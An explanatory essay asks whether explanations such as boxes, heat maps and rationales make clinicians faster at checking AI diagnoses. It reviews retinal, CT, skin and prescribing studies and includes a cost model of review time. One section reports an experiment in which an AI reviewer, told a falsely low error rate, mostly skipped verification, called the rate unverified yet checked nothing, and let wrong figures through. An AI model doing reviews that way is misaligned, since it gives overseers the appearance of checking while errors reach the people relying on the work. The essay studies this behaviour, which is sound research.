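# Do explanations make it faster for people to check an automated diagnosis?

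## What does it mean to check an automated diagnosis, and what is being compared?

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. Mild cases usually cause no symptoms, so screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and look for early signs, such as tiny bulges in the vessel walls and small spots of bleeding. Software can now read these photographs, but Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* that current systems still typically need some checking by a human grader.

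Suppose software labels a photograph of a retina "diabetic retinopathy, 87%", and an eye specialist must confirm or reject that guess. With only the guess, she has to search the whole retina for whatever might have prompted it. If she finds nothing, she must decide whether she overlooked a lesion or the software is wrong. Now suppose the photograph also has a dozen small boxes around the patches that contributed most to the guess. She can look there first, and if one box holds an obvious haemorrhage, a few seconds may be enough. If the boxes hold only dust and reflections, she has reason to doubt the guess, although a real lesion could still lie outside them. It is uncertain whether the boxes save her time, and whether she catches fewer of the software's mistakes when she has them.

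### The guess and the check

A classifier is a program that assigns a case a label from a fixed list, usually with a confidence score. It learns to do this from examples that people have already labelled. The label is a diagnosis when it names what is wrong with the case, which can be a patient, a mistyped database entry or a crashed program. Newer systems that write whole medical reports are not strictly classifiers, but each finding they report is still a guess that someone has to accept or reject.

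A bare label is the system's guess, either alone or with only its confidence score. The score counts as part of the bare label because it indicates how much to doubt the guess but not where to look. An explanation is anything else on the screen that supports the guess.

Validation is the person's decision to accept or reject the system's guess. In diagnosis, the person starts from the case and has to produce the answer. The difference is small when there are only two possible labels, since rejecting "retinopathy" means answering "no retinopathy", but large when there are many. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had 153 primary care physicians name skin diseases in free text, with auto-completion from a list of 445. A physician who rejects the system's guess in that task still has to make the entire diagnosis. Measuring the time until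 the final answer therefore combines the time taken to reject a wrong guess with the time taken to replace it.

Many experiments measure validation indirectly, by showing participants the guess, asking them for a diagnosis, and counting a match as acceptance. This is a reasonable proxy with a known weakness, because a participant who answers "retinopathy" when the guess is "retinopathy" may have checked the guess carefully or never looked at it.

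### Kinds of explanation

The boxes on the retina are one way to mark regions of an image. A more common way is a heat map, a coloured overlay whose warm-coloured areas contributed most to the guess. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, write that heat maps and feature scores are the usual explanations in gastroenterology, and that researchers rarely test what clinicians understand from them.

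Quoting facts from a written record can show a checker where to look, as boxes do on an image. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that predicts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. One of its explanations is a rule made of facts from the chart: lactate above 1.4 at 20.4 hours after admission, then, at 25.8 hours, a heart rate above 92, a respiratory rate above 20 and an oxygen setting above 21. A nurse can look up each value, but she cannot look up the rule's further claim that, while these conditions hold, changes to the rest of the record are unlikely to bring the patient out of the high-risk group.

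Feature scores assign a number to each input. For the same example patient, the oxygen setting at 25.8 hours had a score of 4.5, meaning it pushed the predicted risk up by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average input did. A clinician can find the oxygen setting in the chart but can't confirm the score by looking at the patient, because the score is a fact about the model. Brown and colleagues also tested counterfactuals, which show the changes to the record, such as a lower heart rate and a higher blood pressure, that would have moved the patient below the alarm threshold.

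Similar cases are earlier examples that resemble the one being diagnosed. In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, the system retrieved images that looked like the patient's and had the same label as its guess. Because the labels must match, a wrong guess brings up images of the wrong disease, and the reviewer sees no similar images that would support a different diagnosis.

A written rationale is a prose argument for a diagnosis. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) describes a model that writes a step-by-step reading of a CT scan before it gives its findings. One narration in its training data links a tiny stone where the right ureter meets the bladder to mild swelling upstream. This rationale names a place, so a radiologist can look there. Other rationales give a clinician much less to check, such as "the border is irregular", which may be true of many of the moles seen in a clinic.

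The useful distinction is whether an explanation, whatever its form, gives supporting evidence, meaning that it points to material in the case itself that the reviewer can inspect directly, such as the boxes, the lactate value or the stone. Any advantage of supporting evidence comes from its verifiability, which is how easily a person can establish from the explanation whether the guess is right. Faithfulness is a different property, which is whether the explanation reflects how the system reached its guess. The retinal model scores small patches of the photograph and averages the scores to get its output, so its boxes come directly from the calculation. The CT model offers no such guarantee, and *NV-Reason-CT* states that the generated reasoning may not represent the model's internal computation, but a reviewer can still check whether the stone is there. For judging whether the guess is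 right, an unfaithful explanation that she can check is more useful than a faithful one that she can't.

### Three conditions, one relevant comparison

A study of explanations can put its participants in three situations:

- No AI: the person sees the case and makes the diagnosis unaided.
- Bare label: the person also sees the system's guess, with or without a confidence score.
- Label plus explanation: the person sees the case, the guess and something that supports it.

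The difference between no AI and the bare label measures the effect of the AI's label, and only the difference between the bare label and the label plus explanation measures the effect of the explanation. Studies often compare no AI with the label plus explanation, which adds the two effects together, and the total can show an improvement even if one of the two made things worse. In a hypothetical study, a reading takes 60 seconds without AI, 40 with the bare label, and 45 with the label and an explanation. The study could report that explainable AI cut reading time by a quarter, even though adding the explanation made readings five seconds slower.

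In *NV-Reason-CT*, two radiologists read ten CT scans without help and then, after a short distraction, read the same scans again with the model's reasoning and a draft report that they could copy and edit. The average time for reading and reporting fell from 26.25 minutes to 13.13. At least four things changed between the two readings. The radiologists had the model's findings, its reasoning and a draft report, and they had already seen the scans. Neither radiologist read the scans with only the model's diagnosis, so the study can't show how much of the time saved, if any, came from the reasoning.

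An earlier study from the chip maker NVIDIA came closer. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) had two radiologists read ten chest X-rays under all three conditions, always in the same order. They report average times only for working by hand and for working with the full reasoning and a draft report. Abnormal cases took about 5.5 minutes by hand and about 2.5 with the reasoning and draft. Normal cases took nearly the same time either way, because hospital software already supplies a template for a normal report. This suggests that much of the saving came from not having to dictate, but there were only two normal cases. The bare labels were assessed by questionnaire. The radiologists mostly disagreed that a list of labels saved them time, since after reading a label such as "pneumothorax" (air around the lung) they still had to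 find it on the image and describe it. Their answers favour explanations, but only the reasoning came with a draft report, which may account for some of the difference.

Some studies compare how long people take to check a label alone with how long they take when it comes with an explanation. One is the study with the retinal boxes, and another is *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), on software that marks brief arousals in sleep recordings. Their results differ on whether explanations make checking faster or slower.

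### What a study has to measure

Review time runs from when the case and the guess appear to when the person records a decision, but published studies often measure it differently. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) displayed the explanation word by word and started timing only after the last word appeared. The measured times leave out any reading people did before then, so they understate how much time the explanations took. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) timed a second decision, which participants made after they had already answered on their own. This isolates the reaction to the guess but leaves out the first look at the case, when a marked region might help most. The CT and X-ray studies timed the writing of a report along with the reading of the images. None of these choices is a mistake, but percentages from studies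 that timed different things are not directly comparable.

Checking time alone is also easy to improve, because the fastest way to check a diagnosis is to accept it unread. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the average number of seconds participants took to agree or disagree with a system, with a note that completion time does not measure performance. Preference ratings do not measure performance either. The 39 nurses and physicians in the study by Brown and colleagues rated feature scores above rules and counterfactuals, but the model had flagged every case they saw as high-risk, and the study did not measure how fast or how well they could tell a right alert from a wrong one.

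A study therefore also needs to measure accuracy in two parts: how often people accept the guess when it is right, and how often they reject it when it is wrong. A missed error is a wrong guess that the reviewer accepts. The table uses invented numbers to show why one overall accuracy figure is not enough. In this example, a system diagnoses 100 cases with only two possible labels, and gets 80 right and 20 wrong.

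| | Bare label | Label plus explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right guesses accepted (of 80) | 68 | 74 |
| Wrong guesses accepted, i.e. missed errors (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Guesses accepted overall | 76% | 88% |
| Average review time | 40 s | 30 s |

With explanations, reviewers were 25% faster and just as accurate overall, but they missed 14 errors instead of 8. Accuracy stayed the same because they accepted six more wrong diagnoses and also six more right ones. A summary that reported only speed and accuracy would be true but would omit the increase in missed errors.

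The general case takes one line of algebra. Let p be the share of the system's guesses that are right, R the share of right guesses that the reviewer accepts and W the share of wrong guesses that the reviewer accepts. With two labels,

accuracy = p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − W).

Users' average accuracy stays the same when W, the share of wrong guesses they accept, rises by p/(1 − p) times as much as R, the share of right guesses they accept. For a system that is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), the factor is 4, so a gain of 7.5 percentage points on right guesses (from 68 to 74 accepted out of 80) offsets a loss of 30 points on wrong ones (from 8 to 14 accepted out of 20). For a system that is right 95% of the time, the factor is 19. Average accuracy therefore becomes a weaker measure of whether users still catch the system's mistakes as the system improves.

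The acceptance rate, which is the share of all guesses that the reviewer accepts, can give a first sign of over-reliance. Over-reliance means accepting guesses more often than their accuracy warrants, such as accepting 88% of guesses from a system that is right 80% of the time. But the acceptance rate doesn't measure how well the reviewer tells correct guesses from wrong ones. A reviewer who accepted 80 of the 100 guesses at random would have an acceptance rate equal to the system's accuracy, but would miss 16 of the 20 errors on average.

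A pattern similar to the invented one appears in real data. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people followed the system more often when it gave an explanation, but much of the increase came on wrong predictions, and their overall accuracy barely changed. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis that split the trials by whether the prediction was correct. Some studies can't make that split precisely because they include few wrong predictions by design. In the skin study, each member of the public judged 12 images, and the system was wrong on two of them. Even with 623 participants, two errors per person are too few to show much about any one person's ability to catch them.

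The two kinds of mistake also do different amounts of harm. A specialist who rejects a correct "no retinopathy" gives someone with healthy eyes another appointment, but if she accepts a wrong one, a person with early disease goes home without follow-up.

### Why the expert's minutes matter

Checking an automated diagnosis matters mainly because experts are scarce. If there were enough of them, a hospital could have every case read from scratch. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the UK's shortage of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts 40% by 2030 if nothing changes. Over the past five years, complex imaging has grown by 5.9% a year, while the workforce that interprets it has grown by 3.9%. Eye specialists are scarce too. *Global eye care workforce 2023 estimates released*, a summary from the International Agency for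 the Prevention of Blindness, estimates that there are 275,551 ophthalmologists worldwide, or 34 per million people.

Each reading can also take a long time. At their unaided pace, the two radiologists in *NV-Reason-CT* would read about 18 CT scans in an eight-hour day. They were reading with unusual care, so routine practice may well be quicker.

Three-quarters of UK radiology departments now use AI, according to the census, and more than half use it to help interpret images. Of those, nearly three-quarters report that it has had no effect on their workload. The census does not establish why. One possible reason, which the X-ray readers described, is that a label saves a radiologist very little work if she has to go through the whole image again to check it.

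## Why might an explanation shorten the check, or lengthen it?

A reviewer who gets a diagnosis without an explanation has only one disease to check for, but she still has to repeat much of the search she would do if diagnosing from scratch. An explanation can save her some of that search by showing her where to look.

How much time an explanation saves depends on whether the software's guess is right. In an invented example, a specialist checks a retinal photograph divided into 200 patches, spending a fifth of a second on each. If one patch contains a haemorrhage and she searches in no particular order, she finds it after about 20 seconds on average. If the software has boxed twelve patches, including that one, and she checks those first, she finds it in a little over a second. If the software wrongly reports disease in a healthy retina, she must still check the other 188 patches after finding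 nothing in the boxes, so the check takes 40 seconds with or without them. She could save most of that time by rejecting the guess as soon as she finds the boxes empty, but she would then also reject correct guesses whose lesion lies outside the boxes. Confirming a guess of "no retinopathy" also takes 40 seconds, because a box can't mark an absence. In this example, the boxes save time only on correct positive guesses, which may be a minority of cases in a screening programme, where many people have healthy eyes.

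Explanations also add work. A written rationale of 250 words takes about a minute to read, which is longer than the whole 40-second check. Its claims may need checking, and they may cover only part of what the reviewer is responsible for. A radiologist who has confirmed a stone in the ureter still has to look at the liver and the spine in the same scan. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, explanations led users to reflect for longer when they disagreed with the model. The extra time may be worthwhile, because the model will be wrong in some of those cases.

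### Explanations that settle the question

Whether an explanation saves more work than it adds depends largely on what the reviewer can conclude from it. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They count an explanation as helping only if the person and the system together do better than either would alone, which they call complementary performance.

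Fok and Weld use a maze as their model case. A system claims that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Given only that claim, a person has to trust it blindly or solve the maze herself. If the system also draws the path, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring can take a very long search, but anyone can check a proposed one by going through the links once.

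The form of an explanation doesn't determine whether it shortens the check. Fok and Weld give two examples that both use highlighted text. In the first, the question is where Albert Einstein was born, and the highlighted sentence, from a trusted source, gives his birthplace as Ulm. Reading that sentence is enough to check the answer. In the second, the question is whether a film review is positive, and the highlighted text praises the special effects, but the reviewer later calls the film terrible. A person who reads only the highlights will accept a wrong answer. To be certain, they would have to read the entire review, just as they would if given the label alone.

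Fok and Weld group medical applications with the film review, as tasks where the usual explanations don't let people verify the answer. That seems too broad for diagnosis. A box around an obvious haemorrhage is much closer to the sentence about Ulm, because the lesion is itself the evidence for the disease. A mole's irregular border is closer to the praise for the special effects, since it is evidence for melanoma but doesn't prove it. A forecast that a ward patient will need intensive care within 24 hours is even harder to check, because the outcome isn't known yet. Fok and Weld do describe verifiability as a spectrum, and they expect that even a drawing of 90% of the path through a maze would reduce the work of checking enough to be useful.

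Fok and Weld also describe a variant of the maze that is closer to diagnosis. It has three exits, and the system claims that one is the nearest. Drawing the path to that exit hardly helps, because the person still doesn't know how long the other two paths are. Drawing the shortest path to each exit would settle it. They offer this as a conjecture and don't test it, but the same problem arises in medicine. A shadow on a chest X-ray may fit both pneumonia and heart failure. Marking the shadow shows that pneumonia is possible, but the radiologist still has to work out whether heart failure fits better. The system in the skin study retrieved only images with the same label as its guess, so it showed evidence for only one diagnosis.

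Explanations can also help a person to reject a wrong guess, for example when software diagnoses lung cancer and highlights an artefact outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this happens less often than one might hope. Systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons, so the explanation of a wrong guess may look sensible. A system can also be right for the wrong reason, so a reviewer who sees the highlighted artefact can't conclude that the patient is healthy. She still has to read the scan from scratch, and the time she spent on the explanation makes the check longer.

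To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification. In the five where it did, people and system together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the system's recommendation and confidence. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public, and a reader inclined to disagree could classify some of the studies differently. The comparison also covers the quality of decisions, not how long people took over them, so it can't show that easy verification saves time, though it ought to.

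### Does it matter whether the explanation is faithful?

Much research on explanations has tried to make them faithful, on the view that misrepresenting how the system reached its guess is a kind of deception. Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important for a single decision. They point out that people also often reach an answer by intuition and then construct a justification that a listener can check. The numerical weights of a large linear model are perfectly faithful, but nobody could use them to check a diagnosis in reasonable time.

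This holds when the reviewer uses the explanation to find evidence in the case, but less well when she uses it to judge the system. The artefact outside the lung counts against the cancer diagnosis only if the software relied on it. If the highlighting is unfaithful, the software may have based its guess on a real tumour somewhere else, and the reviewer has learned nothing about whether to doubt the guess. Fok and Weld also accept that faithful explanations may help a person learn over time what a system is good at. So a reviewer who sees one case can manage with an unfaithful explanation if it points to a visible lesion, but one who works with the same system every day has more reason to care how it reaches its guesses.

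### Whether people bother to check

Even an explanation that would settle the question helps only someone who reads it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats reading it as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefit. They can put effort into the task, by solving it alone or checking the system's answer, or they can accept the answer with no effort and sometimes be wrong. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than it would have been, and has little effect when reading it is about as much work as doing the task.

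In five experiments, 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the drawn route ran through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the drawing made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the drawing accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

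Another group got the same route as a written list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up". They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who had seen no explanation. This is the most informative result for choosing between supporting evidence and written rationales, because the list and the drawing held the same information and differed only in how much work it took to check them against the maze. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

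Benefits mattered as well as costs. When Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to fifty, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions, whether or not they saw the route. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their pay for an explanation. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a drawn route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions.

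These mazes probably make explanations look more useful than they would be in diagnosis, because every wrong route had a visible flaw that anyone could recognise. The explanation of a wrong diagnosis may have no visible flaw, as with the film review, or it may have one that takes years of training to notice. A clinician has much stronger reasons to be careful than fifty cents, but she may also have a queue of patients, which makes each minute of checking harder to spare.

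An older review, Lyell and Coiera's *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), linked over-reliance on automation to the difficulty of checking it. They examined 40 studies, six of them in health care, of people whose automated aids had led them into errors. They found over-reliance even when people were doing a single task, although the prevailing view was that it occurs only when people do several tasks at once. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis and automated output that was complicated to verify. Few of the studies reported whether the effect was statistically significant against a control group, so the link with complexity is suggestive at best.

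*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found little support for the idea that people rely more on software when checking is harder. In the experiment, medical students prescribed drugs for invented patients, and one of the drugs in each scenario was dangerous for the patient. Some scenarios had three drugs, while harder ones had eight and more facts about the patient to consider. Students made more errors when the software's alerts were wrong than when there were no alerts, but this effect was no larger in the harder scenarios. A later analysis found that students who missed the dangerous drug had experienced a lower mental load than those who caught it. They therefore seem more likely to have decided to skip the check than to have been overwhelmed by it.

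*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) also found that students checked less when software advised them. It recorded what 120 students looked at while they had access to a drug reference. When they used the reference, they spent 34% of their time on it without alerts, 27% with wrong alerts and 18% with correct alerts. With wrong alerts, students who didn't open the reference for the dangerous drug were more likely to prescribe it. The study compared alerts with no alerts, so it measured the effect of the software's advice, not of any explanation. Among students with wrong alerts, 46% missed the danger despite having opened the page that described it. An explanation that puts the decisive fact in front of a reviewer makes that fact easier to check, but she can still overlook it.

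### A model of how long to check

A review can therefore get shorter because the check has become easier or because the reviewer does less of it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a simple mathematical model that separates the two. Lijo, an independent researcher, writes about people who check drafts produced by AI, and the model carries over to diagnosis if a wrong guess takes the place of a faulty draft. It uses five quantities:

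- q is the probability that the guess is wrong.
- V is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking.
- k is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to put right an error she has found.
- c is the number of minutes that a missed error costs later, whoever has to spend them. It is larger than R.

Checking is a search, and the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is

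s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/k).

With k = 5, a checker finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen, with fewer errors found in each minute than in the one before.

The expected total cost of a case, in minutes, is the time spent checking plus the cost of a possible error:

V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c].

An extra minute of checking reduces the second part by q × (c − R)/k × exp(−V/k). The reviewer should continue while that saving is greater than the minute it costs and stop when the two are equal. Solving for V gives the best checking time,

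V* = k × ln(q/q0), where q0 = k/(c − R).

If q is below q0, checking isn't worthwhile, so V* is zero. Otherwise, the share of all cases that end in a missed error is q × exp(−V*/k), which equals q0.

So as the system becomes more accurate, a reviewer who checks optimally spends less time checking, but her missed-error rate stays the same until the system is so accurate that she stops checking. While she is still checking, reducing that rate requires changing something else, most obviously k. An explanation that makes errors easier to find lowers k, which in turn lowers q0.

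The model assumes that each case contains at most one error that matters, that the search follows the curve above, and that a corrected case is right. It also assumes a reviewer who never mistakes a right guess for a wrong one, and who chooses V to minimise the total cost, including the part that falls on other people, given what she believes q to be. She decides beforehand how long to check, and doesn't stop when she finds something.

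Lijo relaxed two of these assumptions. If the reviewer stops at the first error, the missed-error rate is no longer quite constant, but it stays below 1% of cases in his examples. If the search follows a differently shaped curve, the logarithmic formula fails. The model is also harder to apply to diagnosis because its reviewer can find proof that a guess is wrong but never proof that it is right. If she finds no error, she can only grow more confident over time. But a specialist who sees an obvious haemorrhage has proof that "retinopathy" is right and can stop at once. The model may therefore understate how much time supporting evidence can save when a positive guess is correct.

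### Two ways to be faster

The following figures are illustrative and chosen for convenience. Finding an error takes 5 minutes on average (k = 5), correcting it takes 10 minutes (R = 10), and missing it loses ten hours (c = 600). The system is wrong in 20% of cases.

With a bare label, q0 is 5/590, or 0.85%, and the reviewer should check for 5 × ln(0.20/0.0085), or about 15.8 minutes. She then misses an error in 0.85% of all cases, or about one wrong guess in 24. If an explanation cuts k to 3 minutes, the best checking time falls to about 11.0 minutes and missed errors fall to 0.51%. She is faster overall if she can read the explanation in less than the 4.8 minutes it saves. Counting the time later lost to missed errors, the explanation saves about 6.8 minutes per case before reading time, so one that takes six minutes to read would slow her down but still save time overall.

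If an explanation leaves k at 5 but leads the reviewer to believe that the system is wrong in only 2% of cases, she checks for about 4.3 minutes and misses an error in about 8.5% of cases, ten times as many as before. Lijo calls this result "faster and worse". The table also includes a reviewer whose explanation reassures her only a little.

| Reviewer | k | Error rate she believes | Checking time | Missed errors (share of all cases) | Total cost per case |
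|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare label | 5 min | 20% | 15.8 min | 0.85% | 22.8 min |
| Explanation that makes errors easier to find | 3 min | 20% | 11.0 min | 0.51% | 16.0 min |
| Explanation that reassures a little | 5 min | 7.7% | 11.0 min | 2.2% | 26.1 min |
| Explanation that reassures a lot | 5 min | 2% | 4.3 min | 8.5% | 56.3 min |

*The true error rate is 20% throughout. Total cost includes checking, corrections and the later cost of missed errors, but not the time needed to read the explanation.*

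The two reviewers in the middle rows both spend 11.0 minutes checking. One misses fewer errors than she did with a bare label, and the other misses more than twice as many. In a study that recorded only review time, their two explanations would look equally good, and the one in the last row would look better than both.

For a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m but still does some checking, the model gives an exact loss of k × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes per case, which is 33.5 minutes when k = 5 and m = 10. Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten leads to a loss of only about 7 minutes. Whatever curve the search follows, exponential or not, a reviewer who thinks errors are rarer will check for the same time or less, and miss as many errors or more.

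An explanation can make errors easier to find while also making the reviewer less inclined to look for them. The model can't predict which effect will be larger.

An explanation that makes checking more efficient doesn't always make the check shorter. If the system in the illustration were wrong in only 1% of cases, the reviewer with a bare label would check for about 0.8 minutes, since a longer search would rarely be worth it. With the explanation that cuts k to 3, it would be worth checking for about 2.0 minutes, and she would miss fewer errors. In this example, lowering k shortens the check only when the error rate is more than about 2.8 times q0. So for a very accurate system, a good explanation might increase the checking time measured in a study.

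### What Lijo tested

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, not on people. The reviewer was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs, each containing nine figures, at most one of them wrong. It could look up the original figures one line at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours.

In one experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When the instructions gave the true rate, no errors got through. When they gave 3% instead, the AI looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't help. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that instruction, the AI described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

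This fits "faster and worse", but another result doesn't fit the formula for V*. In a separate experiment with true error rates, the AI reviewer looked up either no lines or all nine in 96% of reviews, whereas the formula predicts that checking increases gradually. The AI was also more dependable than the medical students at correcting errors once it had looked in the right place. In the first experiment, it corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so it missed errors only when it hadn't looked up such a line. People will miss some errors even when they do look in the right place.

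Lijo told the AI what error rate to expect, which corresponds to changing the reviewer's belief. Lijo did not test the prediction most relevant to explanations, which concerns what happens when outputs become easier to verify.

### The price of a missed error

Lijo also proposes two measures that don't depend on the model. Time saved is the share of the original working time that the new way of working does not use, calculated from average times:

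time saved = 1 − (average time with the tool)/(average time without it).

Excess missed errors is the share of finished cases that contain an error when people use the tool, minus the share when they don't. To measure it, an independent auditor has to check finished work from both groups without knowing which group it came from. Lijo compares AI assistance with unaided work, so a test of explanations would instead have to compare diagnoses that come with an explanation with diagnoses given alone.

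If a tool saves time but lets more errors through, whether to use it depends on how long a missed error takes to deal with. Lijo's break-even cost is the minutes saved per case divided by the extra missed errors per case. A tool that saves 18 minutes per case and lets through three more errors per hundred cases has a break-even cost of 18/0.03, or 600 minutes, so it is worth using only if a missed error takes less than ten hours to deal with. A tool that makes people slower but more accurate is worth using only if a missed error takes longer to deal with than the break-even figure.

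Lijo applies this to a published experiment in which consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers chose because AI handled it badly. Unaided consultants took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those given GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% got it right. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so the break-even point was about 47 minutes per wrong answer. For the most reassuring explanation in the table above, the break-even point is about 160 minutes per missed error, and that illustration counts each missed error as 600 minutes lost.

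For diagnosis, Lijo's measure needs to weight the two kinds of mistake separately. Lijo counts as an error anything that the person who ordered the work would send back, which would include a correct guess that the reviewer rejected. In the earlier example with 100 cases, explanations saved ten seconds per review, and reviewers missed six more errors but wrongly rejected six fewer guesses. By Lijo's count, the explanations saved time without adding errors. If the two mistakes are weighted differently, the explanations are worth using only when preventing a missed error is worth less than 167 seconds (10/0.06) more than preventing a wrong rejection. In eye screening, it is hard to believe that the difference between an untreated disease and an unnecessary appointment is worth less than three minutes.

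## Do clinicians check a diagnosis faster when they see the evidence for it?

In the most direct test with clinicians, Djoumessi and colleagues timed six ophthalmologists reading retinal photographs with no AI, with only the AI's label, and with the label plus boxes around suspicious regions. The label alone saved no time, but the ophthalmologists took about a quarter less time when they also saw the boxes. Comparisons on fetal scans, skin lesions and sleep recordings have not found a saving.

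### How the retinal software chooses its boxes

The model scores overlapping patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 3,600 of them in a photograph 512 pixels wide. It scores each patch without using the rest of the image, arranges the scores in a map, and averages them.

Training minimises the sum of two terms:

classification error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the scores on the map),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. That term pushes most scores towards zero, so the evidence ends up in a few places. The software then draws up to twelve boxes around the highest-scoring squares. Together they cover at most 5% of the image.

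Three ophthalmologists marked the lesions on 65 photographs of diseased eyes, and 96% of the boxes contained a lesion they had marked. This was 97% for moderate disease but only 78% for mild disease, where lesions are few and small. Djoumessi and colleagues did not measure how many lesions lay outside the boxes. A reader could therefore expect most boxes to contain a lesion, but had no reason to assume the rest of the retina was healthy.

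The boxes were less useful for exposing false alarms. Two clinicians looked at 30 photographs that the model had confidently but wrongly labelled as diseased. The boxes typically contained real abnormalities, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, but these were too few or too mild for a diagnosis. These errors fit Fok and Weld's warning that systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons. A reader who checked only whether the boxes contained lesions would have accepted many of these wrong diagnoses.

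### What the six ophthalmologists did

In each of three tasks, the readers classified 60 photographs as "DR" (diabetic retinopathy) or "No DR". Twenty showed healthy eyes, twenty mild disease and twenty moderate disease. The researchers chose each set of twenty so that the model had classified 15 correctly and five incorrectly. This fixed its accuracy at 75%, compared with 91% on the full test set. The readers could use a digital magnifier but had no information about the patient beyond the photograph. The recorded time included both making the diagnosis and rating their confidence.

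| | No AI | Bare label | Label plus boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs: time | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |
| All photographs: accuracy | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Healthy: time | 15.8 s | 16.3 s | 11.2 s |
| Healthy: accuracy | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Mild disease: time | 15.2 s | 17.5 s | 12.1 s |
| Mild disease: accuracy | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Moderate disease: time | 13.8 s | 11.7 s | 10.1 s |
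| Moderate disease: accuracy | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.8% |

*The accuracies for moderate disease follow from the other accuracy figures. The overall times are slightly higher than the average of the three groups, probably because they come from a separate statistical model.*

The label raised accuracy by almost 15 percentage points, to about the model's own level, but did not make the readers faster. Adding the boxes saved 4.2 seconds per photograph, or 26%, and raised accuracy by less than three points. A study that compared only the first and last columns could not have separated the effect of the label from that of the boxes.

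The boxes seem to have helped most with mild disease, where a reader may have to find one or two tiny bulges in the whole retina. They saved 5.4 seconds, and accuracy rose from 61.7% to 73.3%, although that rise could be due to chance (p = 0.13). With moderate disease, where the lesions are easier to find without help, the boxes saved only 1.6 seconds, which could also be due to chance, and made no difference to accuracy.

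The boxes saved 5.1 seconds on healthy eyes, almost as much as on mild disease. This is harder to explain, because healthy eyes have no disease to mark. Perhaps the readers took few or no boxes as a sign that there was little to find, and searched less. That reduced their accuracy on healthy eyes only slightly, but the same habit would be dangerous if the software labelled a diseased eye healthy. Or the readers may just have been quicker by the time they reached the third task.

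### When the model was wrong

Djoumessi and colleagues found that when the model's guess was wrong, readers decided faster with the label plus boxes than with the label alone (p = 0.003), with no difference in accuracy (p = 0.95). They conclude that the model's errors did not harm the readers' decisions.

There are too few data to support that conclusion. Six readers judging 15 wrong guesses per task made only 90 decisions in each condition. The margin of error on the difference is therefore about 15 percentage points either way, so the boxes could have led readers to miss noticeably more errors without the study detecting it. The analysis also combined two kinds of mistake. Five of the 15 wrong guesses were false alarms, where the boxes gave the reader something to inspect and reject. The other ten were diseased eyes labelled "No DR", where the boxes may have given the reader nothing to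 inspect.

Another result in the same analysis looks doubtful. Djoumessi and colleagues report that the boxes improved accuracy over the bare label when the model was right (p < 0.0001). But readers made only about ten more correct decisions out of 360 with the boxes. If their accuracy didn't change on the cases the model got wrong, a gain of ten among the 270 it got right is too small to give such a low p-value.

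### Could practice explain the saving?

Djoumessi and colleagues number reading without AI as task one, with only the AI's label as task two, and with the label and boxes as task three. They don't report varying the order, or whether the readers saw the same 60 photographs in each task. If everyone did the task with boxes last, some of the time saved may have come from practice with the task and the software, and if the photographs were also the same, the readers had already seen each one twice.

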